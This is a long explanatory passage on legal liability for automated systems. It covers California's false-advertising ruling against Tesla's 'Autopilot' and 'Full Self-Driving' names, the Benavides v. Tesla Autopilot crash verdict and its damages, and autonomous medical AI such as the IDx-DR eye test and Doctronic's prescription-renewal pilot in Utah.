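Judge Juliet Cox heard the case in Oakland from 21 to 25 July 2025. The DMV wanted a 30-day halt to Tesla's sales, compensation for owners and changes to the marketing, according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*.

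Cox asked what a reasonable consumer would believe after seeing the advertising. Under this test, a statement can break the law without being literally false, and the DMV doesn't have to identify a customer who was misled. Cox looked at the advertisements and at surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the decision at some length. The electric-car news site is very critical of Tesla on this subject, but the quotations are clear enough.

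| Tesla's wording | Tesla's explanation | The judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot | Not "unambiguously false", but misleading |
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | No reasonable person would take the name literally | "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" |
| Trips with "no action required" | A statement of what Tesla intended for the future | A claim about the present, because Tesla wrote it in the present tense |

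Cox found that a reasonable person could think a car on "Autopilot" doesn't need their constant attention. IIHS's telephone survey had found that nearly half of drivers thought the name meant they could take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's explanation of the name is reasonable as far as it goes, since airline pilots do have to supervise their autopilots. But Cox placed the name in an "unlawful tradition" of using "ambiguity to mislead consumers while maintaining some level of deniability". A seller can therefore break the law by using a word that has an innocent meaning if the seller benefits when customers misunderstand it.

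If no reasonable person could believe that "Full Self-Driving" drives the car by itself, as Tesla argues, it is hard to see why Tesla chose the name. The surrounding text also suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy. A buyer who believed that might well conclude that the instruction to supervise was there to satisfy regulators and that the car didn't need supervision.

### Why the disclaimers did not save the names

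Tesla told buyers on its website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV answered that this disclaimer contradicted the original claims and "does not cure the violation".

A disclaimer works when it limits a claim without contradicting it. "Two-day delivery" is still mostly true if the seller adds "except on islands." But "the driver must do part of the driving" contradicts "Full Self-Driving," so the customer has to guess which statement the company means. Many customers will also hear the name from friends or in the news long before they see the warning.

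This reasoning is weaker for "Autopilot". A warning can settle what an ambiguous word means, so Tesla might have won on this point if it had used only that name, with a prominent warning beside it. But Tesla put the name on a page where it invited buyers to tell the car where to go and leave the rest to the car.

Two weeks before the DMV's decision, a federal appeals court gave a similar warning much more weight. Investors had sued Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, over statements that the technology was safer than human drivers. Because Tesla had said a "fully attentive driver" was necessary, the court read Musk as claiming only that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). The two outcomes are compatible because courts generally expect investors to read a company's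 statements together, while a person shopping for a car probably reads less carefully.

### From two suspensions to none

In a proposed decision of 20 November 2025, Cox recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days each. Tesla called this "draconian". Cox replied that without such a penalty there was no reason to believe Tesla would stop misleading the public, and that changing the wording again would not burden Tesla, since it had already done so several times. She refused to order compensation, because the case hadn't established how much money the claims had cost anyone and calculating the amount would have been impractical.

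The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so that suspension will never take effect. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" and would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days only if Tesla did not. Several news reports gave the deadline as 90 days, but the DMV's own figure is 60.

Even the lighter threat, a month without sales, was serious. Tesla registered about 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month. At an assumed $45,000 per car, a month's suspension would have delayed about $675 million in revenue, though many of those buyers would have waited. Changing a name costs little by comparison, so Tesla's compliance isn't surprising.

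The order required nothing further on "Full Self-Driving", the name Cox had criticised more harshly, because Tesla had already changed it to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV evidently thinks a caveat works better in the name than further down the page. Anyone who reads the whole name will see the caveat, but the name still contradicts itself, and the British government thinks such a caveat isn't enough.

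### Tesla's defences

Tesla's main argument is that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car wasn't autonomous. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* quotes this claim from the company's lawsuit. It is a good answer to an owner who claims never to have known about the duty to supervise, but a weaker defence of the advertising, which influences people before they buy, when they are deciding whether to visit the showroom. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, even people who had received accurate warnings overestimated what the car could do.

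Tesla also argues that California tolerated the names for years. The DMV looked into "Autopilot" in 2014 and several of Tesla's phrases in 2017, and took no action either time. In 2016 it considered banning terms such as "self-driving" for cars that weren't autonomous, but left the ban out of its regulations. In its December 2023 filing, Tesla says it "relied upon" this "implicit approval". *Tesla says California agency implicitly approved of its 'Autopilot' brand* (Henderson and Jin, 2023) describes the filing in detail.

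This argument has some merit. A company can fairly complain if a regulator watches it build a brand for a decade and then suddenly punishes it for that brand. But an agency may fail to act because it is busy or slow, and its silence doesn't make a misleading claim accurate. The consumer groups' letters were also public, so Tesla knew by 2018 that people considered the names illegal. The argument is much stronger against a penalty for past advertising than against an order to stop, and the DMV's final order imposed no penalty if Tesla complied.

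Tesla's free-speech defence probably adds little. Tesla claims that California's rules restrict speech that is "truthful and nonmisleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*. American constitutional law protects truthful advertising but not misleading advertising, so a court would first have to decide whether the names were misleading, which the parties were already disputing.

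After the decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer" had come forward, and its lawsuit says the DMV relied almost entirely on the testimony of one law professor. The law didn't require the DMV to call customers as witnesses, and several buyers had already sued Tesla over the same claims. But Tesla's criticism is partly fair, because the question was what ordinary people would believe, and a law professor has no special knowledge of that. Testimony from a few confused owners, or a careful experiment comparing "Autopilot" with a neutral name, would have made the case stronger.

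Some of the evidence that buyers were confused came from Tesla itself. It hired a polling expert, whose survey found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused about the systems' capabilities because of their names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. If that summary is accurate, about two thirds of buyers weren't confused, which is too few for a feature that can kill people if the driver misunderstands it.

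### New names and a lawsuit

Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and now calls the basic feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". It also replaced the one-time $8,000 price for Full Self-Driving with a subscription at $99 a month. The subscription may be worth more to Tesla than the old name, because subscribers pay for what the software does that month, whereas people who paid $8,000 could expect the car to drive itself eventually, as Tesla had promised.

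On 17 February the California DMV confirmed that Tesla had done enough to avoid a suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla had already sued by then. In a complaint dated 13 February, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set aside an order that it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser, according to Konnath (2026), *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla also wants to be free to use the old names again. The case number is 26STCP00629, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, so the finding stands for now.

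Even after complying with the order, Tesla had reason to fight it, because the finding could be expensive in other cases. A person injured in a crash could cite it as evidence that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. The DMV's decision wouldn't bind the jury, and the judge might not let the jury hear about it. Still, Tesla is better off without the finding, particularly after the Benavides verdict of August 2025, in which a Florida jury held the company partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash.

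A court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the evidence given at the original hearing. Tesla's best chance is therefore probably to challenge the finding on "Autopilot", because the word's meaning is open to argument and the DMV's evidence was thin. Tesla would find it much harder to persuade a judge that "Full Self-Driving Capability" accurately described a car that couldn't drive itself.

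### Why buyers cannot sue together

People who had bought Full Self-Driving, some for as much as $15,000, got no money from the DMV case. A group of California buyers had sued in federal court, mainly over Tesla's claim that every car it had built since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Musk told reporters at a press conference in October 2016 that all new cars had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy".

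Musk undermined the claim in April 2026 when he acknowledged that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 lack the computers and cameras needed to drive without supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

But the buyers also had to show that they could sue as a class, with a single case covering thousands of people. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed a class for Tesla's claim about its hardware. According to the summary of her order in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025), that claim was on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 until August 2024 and on other pages for part of that time. Lin did not allow a class for a second claim, that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within a year, because the buyers hadn't shown that everyone was exposed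 to it.

Tesla appealed, and on 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out Lin's order. Federal rules allow this kind of class action only if the questions that buyers have in common outweigh the individual ones. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges held there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before the purchase. For example, one buyer may have studied the Autopilot page, while another may have ordered the car after a ride with a neighbour and never read it. *Losavio v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had supported Tesla in the appeal, also records that the buyers failed to meet the federal requirement.

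The court didn't decide whether Tesla's claim was true, and the buyers can still sue individually. Most won't, because a lawyer could easily cost more than the $8,000 at stake, but a few owners have won in small claims courts. The buyers have asked all the active judges of the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the standard for such cases, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests.

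Tesla's unusual way of selling cars helped it here. Every buyer has presumably seen a false claim printed on a label, but Tesla argued that it had used neither a product label nor a traditional mass advertising campaign. The DMV had an easier task because it only had to show that Tesla had published misleading statements, not which buyers had read them. When a seller advertises mainly through its website and its chief executive, a regulator may be the only opponent able to challenge the advertising as a whole.

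### Very old drivers and texting

Tesla has raised a different problem since February 2026 by promoting its supervised system to older people. In March it reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying out a Cybertruck and added that the system "can give you back your freedom". In July it posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego, using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to run errands and visit her family. Musk wrote on X that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts these messages with Tesla's support page, which still tells drivers to watch the road and warns that no feature replaces an attentive person.

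None of the quoted sentences is plainly false, and the product's name now includes the word "Supervised". The problem is that the sentences address people whose eyesight or reactions are failing, who are the least able to supervise a car. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the same limits that make someone want the software make them "a poor backup" for it. Older people were also slower to respond in one of the takeover experiments described earlier.

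White's profession gives him a reason to expect lawsuits, and there is a reasonable counterargument. A 93-year-old with a licence may drive with or without the software. If the software prevents more crashes than it causes through errors she fails to correct, she is safer with it, as Musk claims. To show this, Tesla would need crash rates for drivers over 85 with and without the system, and it does not appear to have published any. The case for the software is weaker for someone who would have given up driving but continues because of the video, since the software should then be compared with taking a taxi.

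Musk's remarks on texting go further, because they concern the driver's duty to watch the road. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, he told shareholders that the company would soon let people text while the car drove. In early December, an owner asked on X whether the latest version allowed it, and Musk replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Both remarks came before the DMV's decision of 16 December, so they didn't break any promise Tesla made afterwards. But in the second, Musk told people already using the software that they could sometimes look away from the road. A driver fined for texting in California couldn't have used Musk's post as a defence.

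### Whether an executive's posts are advertising

The DMV's accusation covered Tesla's written marketing, mostly on its website, and left out Musk's posts. This avoided a difficult question, because Musk has made bolder claims than the website did but, as the Los Angeles Times noted in 2023, usually hedged them with words such as "expect" and "hope".

California's test for commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech, probably covers some of his posts. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the state's supreme court considered whether Nike's press releases and letters about its factories were commercial speech. It looked at whether the speaker was in business, whether the intended audience included likely customers, and whether the content was a factual claim about the company's own products or operations. Nike's letters qualified even though they didn't look like advertisements.

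Musk's answer on texting seems to meet this test easily. He runs Tesla, an owner had asked him about a Tesla feature, and he answered with a statement of fact. A prediction that cars will drive themselves next year is harder to classify, because a forecast that turns out wrong was not necessarily a false statement. Tesla could also argue that Musk posts in a personal capacity, on subjects that include rockets and politics. That argument is weak for posts about Tesla's cars, because the company told investors in 2013 that it might announce corporate news through his account.

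Lawyers for buyers treat Musk's words as advertising. A *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in June in a case related to the one before Judge Lin, presents the 2016 press conference as part of Tesla's marketing campaign. Lin had also counted Musk's statement among the ways the hardware claim reached the public. The Ninth Circuit objected that not every buyer had seen the claim, which leaves open whether an executive's remarks can be advertising.

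Electrek interprets the DMV's decision as requiring Tesla to stop making any misleading public statements. The DMV describes a narrower order, which concerns the term "Autopilot". A post by Musk is therefore unlikely to revive the suspension by itself, and the DMV would probably have to bring a new case. It could do so under the 2023 naming law, but that law covers names and marketing materials, and no court appears to have decided whether a post on X is marketing material. It would be sensible for the legislature to settle this, because posts by a chief executive with a huge following can lead people to disregard the company's disclaimers.

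### Munich and Washington

In 2020, five years before California reached a similar conclusion, a Munich court ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and its claims about full self-driving were misleading, and ordered the company to remove them from its German website. Musk dismissed the dispute as semantics. Another German ruling later lifted the ban, according to CleanTechnica's *Autopilot & Full Self Driving* (2022). Tesla later changed a product name in Europe while seeking approval there, which suggests that a regulator that controls market access can get a name changed without winning a lawsuit.

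The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, has mostly approached the problem through the design of the car. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 and widened it in June 2022 to look at how the system keeps drivers engaged, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2023). In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars after the agency found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. NHTSA later began investigating whether the recall had worked. Since October 2025 it has also been examining 2.88 million cars over reports that Full Self-Driving ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It is asking, among other things, whether drivers had enough time to supervise the system, without which even an accurate name and a perfect warning would not have helped.

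In May 2024, NHTSA officials told Tesla that posts it had shared on X, including one about a man whose car drove him to hospital during a heart attack, could lead people to treat the supervised system as a chauffeur. They asked the company to reconsider its communications. Tesla replied that its manual and other materials tell drivers to stay attentive, much as it argued in California. NHTSA could only ask, because its main powers concern defective vehicles. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and it has had the consumer groups' complaint about "Autopilot" since May 2018.

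## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the blame

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a driver using Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla's manual told the driver to watch the road, and he admitted that he hadn't. The jury still awarded $243 million against Tesla, most of it in punitive damages. Unlike California's regulator, the plaintiffs had to prove that Tesla's design or warnings helped cause a crash.

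### What happened on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The two-lane rural road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot was steering and limited the car to 45 mph, as it did on roads like this, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. A message on the screen warned him that the cruise control would no longer brake, but Autopilot kept steering.

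About a minute later McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator.

The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It didn't warn McGee about any of them or apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and gave only a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to notice because he was looking at the floor. But he also had at least 1,000 feet of clear view, or about 11 seconds at that speed, in which to see the junction and stop.

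### What McGee believed and what Tesla knew

McGee knew that the car wasn't self-driving, that it wouldn't stop for stop signs and that he was responsible for it. He also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). These beliefs are compatible. Judge Beth Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in. Many drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment held a similar mix of beliefs.

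Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

McGee had also repeatedly misused Autopilot. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use. This history makes the case against Tesla much stronger than if an otherwise careful driver had dropped his phone once.

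### Defective design

The plaintiffs' two main claims before the jury were defective design and failure to warn. Florida courts use two tests for defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

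The plaintiffs criticised three parts of the design. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) answered each of them:

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Cadillac's Super Cruise already refused to run outside approved roads | Super Cruise was a hands-free system and the only exception in 2019; more than 70 models left the choice to the driver |
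| The car monitored hands, not eyes | McGee was holding the wheel but not looking; a camera would have noticed | Only four cars had such cameras at the time |
| The car detected the Tahoe but did not brake or warn | There was enough time to prevent the crash or at least reduce the speed | Systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane |

Tesla's strongest answer is on braking, because the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car that would have stopped in these conditions. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which Tesla describes as telling the car to "go".

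The argument that Autopilot should have been restricted to approved roads is harder for Tesla to answer. Tesla says the restriction made little sense for a system that followed lane markings instead of maps. But the car already applied a lower speed limit off the highway, so it seems the software could tell highways from other roads.

### Warnings that the driver never read

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee about an obvious danger, since every driver knows not to look away from the road. Bloom defined the danger differently, as relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and found that reasonable people could disagree about how obvious that danger was.

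She then considered the messages on the car's screen. They told drivers to hold the wheel and be ready to take over, but didn't mention that someone could be hurt or killed if they didn't. Under Florida law, that omission made the messages instructions rather than adequate warnings.

The manual did mention injury and death, and its wording appeared clear to Bloom. McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat the claim in Florida, because a better warning can't help someone who doesn't read it. The plaintiffs answered that the manual was available only electronically and hard to find on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left that question to the jury. Tesla can reasonably reply that McGee never read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

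### How Musk's statements reached the jury

Before McGee bought the car, Tesla released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Musk said the car's radar would let it brake for any dense object, even "an alien spaceship". Two days before the crash, he compared a human intervening in automated driving to someone operating an elevator by hand with a big lever.

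There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard any of Musk's statements. But the consumer-expectation test depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, so Bloom admitted Musk's statements about Autopilot in general, though not predictions that clearly concerned future self-driving cars. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers ignored this limit, and points out that Musk had also said Autopilot didn't account for stop signs.

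A seller's public claims can therefore help to prove a defect even if the user never heard them, so Benavides and Angulo did not have to show who had seen which claim. That issue later blocked the California buyers' class action.

At the close of evidence, Bloom ruled that Musk's statements couldn't support punitive damages, because they hadn't caused the crash.

### Whether McGee was the only cause

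Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash, in which case the company would not be liable under Florida law. He had stopped at the junction dozens of times. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in any car, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign.

Bloom rejected this argument before the trial, in June 2025. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes and that a company's conduct doesn't have to be the main one. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent and that McGee relied on it. His admission therefore established his own fault but didn't rule out Tesla's.

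In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports.

Nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for the phone in an ordinary car. He would have had a strong reason not to, because a car that isn't steering itself soon drifts off the road, but some drivers reach for their phones anyway. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts. That might well have prevented McGee from using Autopilot that night, but he could still have used his phone.

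### What 33% comes to

The jury put the victims' total losses at $129 million, made up of $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's side. Tesla owes 33% of that:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

McGee's 67% comes to $86.43 million. Tesla doesn't have to pay any of it, and the plaintiffs can't recover it from McGee because he had already settled with them. They keep whatever he paid them in the settlement.

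The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. That brought Tesla's total liability to $242.57 million.

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded". Tesla argues that this means three times its own share of those damages, or $127.71 million. If the cap is instead three times the full $129 million, it is $387 million, and the punitive award falls below it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to its share of the compensatory damages, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

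| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |

Tesla's reading of the cap has some logic. Under the other reading, a company that was 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. But punitive damages are meant to punish the company's own bad behaviour, and a careless driver's involvement doesn't make that behaviour any better.

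Before the trial, Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million. Leaving aside legal fees and interest, refusing will have saved Tesla money only if the courts cut the punitive damages below about $17 million or reduce the compensation too. Tesla has asked for the compensation to be reduced to about $23 million.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

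The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which an association of property and casualty insurers joined. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

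The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts rarely find this in product cases. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the family in another fatal Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, seek punitive damages. It found that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Bloom distinguished that case because the evidence in Benavides indicated that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla replies that the evidence in the two cases was materially the same.

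The jury also heard evidence that might not exist in another case. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding crash data, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Bloom ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but one of the plaintiffs' experts later told the press she thought it was why the jury awarded them. If the Eleventh Circuit decides the jury should not have heard the evidence, it could order a new trial.

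### One verdict among many cases

Tesla had won earlier trials. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury cleared it over a crash in which a Model S on Autopilot swerved into a kerb. Later that year it won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that crash had been drinking.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. That probably helped the plaintiffs. Benavides and Angulo had never accepted a warning or chosen to trust the car, so Tesla couldn't blame them. The jury could blame McGee and still find against Tesla.

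Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*. Dozens more are pending. The settlements suggest that Tesla now considers juries a bigger risk, but they don't establish that Autopilot was defective in those crashes. The cases that go to trial aren't a fair sample either, because a company has good reason to settle those it expects to lose. If the Eleventh Circuit reverses the verdict, plaintiffs will have much less bargaining power.

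### The cost of getting there

Tesla never accepted liability for crashes on Autopilot, and its manual made drivers responsible for watching the road, but neither fully protected it from liability. Benavides's family sued in April 2021, two years after the crash, and the trial began more than four years after that. The appeal is still undecided more than seven and a half years after Benavides died. A losing defendant can usually delay payment during an appeal by posting a bond, so the plaintiffs may not have received anything from Tesla yet.

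Few victims could bring such a case. The plaintiffs needed an accident reconstruction specialist, an expert on automation and a long fight over the car's data. Lawyers will take on that work for a possible nine-figure award. But if the seller were found a third to blame for the motorcyclist's €200,000 in losses, it would owe him about €66,000, which might not cover the experts' fees.

The rider would also depend more on the carmaker in Florida than in Germany or Britain, where the driver's compulsory insurance would pay for the injuries. Florida doesn't require most drivers to carry insurance for injuries to other people. If the driver has no such insurance and little money, the rider may have to sue the carmaker or go without compensation.

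## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

Two American medical companies have told customers from the start that malpractice insurance covers what their software decides without a clinician. Digital Diagnostics sells a test for diabetic eye disease and has accepted liability for the test's mistakes. Doctronic has a chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah, but in May 2026 state officials objected that the company's terms of service ruled out any liability for malpractice.

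### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people who have it need regular eye examinations. Many skip these because they require a separate visit to a specialist. With the IDx-DR software, now called LumineticsCore, staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph both retinas, and no doctor has to look at the photographs. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

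The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018. It was the first device the agency had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The supporting trial took place at ten primary-care sites and produced analysable results for 819 people with diabetes. Specialists at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to judge who had the disease.

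| | Patients | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 198 | 173 (87%) | 25 missed |
| No disease, or only mild disease | 621 | 556 (90%) | 65 referred unnecessarily |

The software beat the targets set before the trial, which were to correctly identify 85% of people with the disease and 82.5% of people without it. Still, of the 581 people it cleared for a year, 25 had disease that needed a specialist's attention.

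The authorisation came with operating limits. For example, the test isn't meant for pregnant women, whose eye disease can progress quickly, or for people who already have persistent blurred vision. The surgery's staff have to ask patients whether any of these limits apply, whereas a Level 3 car has to check its own limits.

### Why the maker accepted liability

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, argues that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm it causes when clinicians use it as approved. A family doctor buys the test because they can't reliably read a retinal photograph. They can't spot a wrong result, so it would be unfair to hold them liable for one. Few doctors would buy the test if they were liable for its mistakes. Abràmoff treats software that only advises a specialist differently, because the specialist still makes the decision and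 can overrule it.

The case for moving liability is stronger here than it was for Mercedes, because nobody at the surgery is waiting to take over from the eye test. The staff can still be at fault in other ways, such as by testing a pregnant patient or failing to pass on a referral.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, adopted a similar position in 2019. Under its policy, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment are "in the best position to manage issues of liability arising directly from" system failure or misdiagnosis. They "must accept this liability" in their agreements with users and through measures such as carrying appropriate medical liability insurance. The policy isn't law, and doctors benefit if liability moves to someone else. But Abràmoff's argument doesn't depend on who benefits, and it holds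 wherever the user can't check the result.

A general promise to accept liability doesn't settle whether the company must pay when the test makes an error within its known error rate. Suppose the test clears a patient who loses the sight in one eye eight months later. If the promise covers every wrong result, the patient has to show only that this result was wrong and caused the loss. If it covers only malfunctions or carelessness, the company can argue that the test misses about one case in eight and that the FDA authorised it knowing this. Reports of Mercedes's promise differed in much the same way. The outcome would depend on the company's contracts and on the court, and no reported case appears to have tested the question.

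The promise is probably fairly cheap to insure because diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly. The next year's test may catch a case that this year's test missed, and a patient may struggle to prove that an earlier referral would have saved their sight. By contrast, a wrongly renewed prescription can do harm within days.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can try out AI under supervision. Its agreement with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025, although the title calls it a draft. Doctronic's service began in January 2026.

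A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software compares the photograph with a national pharmacy database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the software finds no problem, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose. It must refer complicated cases and conflicting information to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

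The original list had 192 medicines, mostly for long-term conditions, and no controlled substances. It included flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and several blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state medical board, said in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

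Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list of drugs the software can renew. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also proposes that the software ask about bleeding and recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen before renewing three of the blood thinners, and that recent blood tests be on file. The proposed blood test requirement is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's statement that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

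The company planned to remove human review in three phases:

| Phase | Original scope | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later made phase 1 stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the original list, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase 2.

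This is an improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. But 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare harm. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 dangerous ones. The agreement also requires the company to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass mark.

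### Doctors were still checking every renewal in August

In phase 1 of Doctronic's Utah program, a physician must approve each prescription renewal. Reports conflict on this, partly because the company describes the service as it is meant to work later. Its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal".

State officials confirmed in April that the pilot was in phase 1. In July Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The latest clear evidence is from about August, when co-founder Matt Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot's first year ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. The office's FAQ still covered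 Doctronic late that month but didn't give its phase, so it is unclear whether the pilot has since been extended or moved to a later phase.

The state's wording could add to the confusion. According to its FAQ, a licensed physician signs and approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the software. By that definition, a doctor will have "approved" every renewal in phase 3, even though no doctor will look at most of them.

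### What 99.2% agreement does not show

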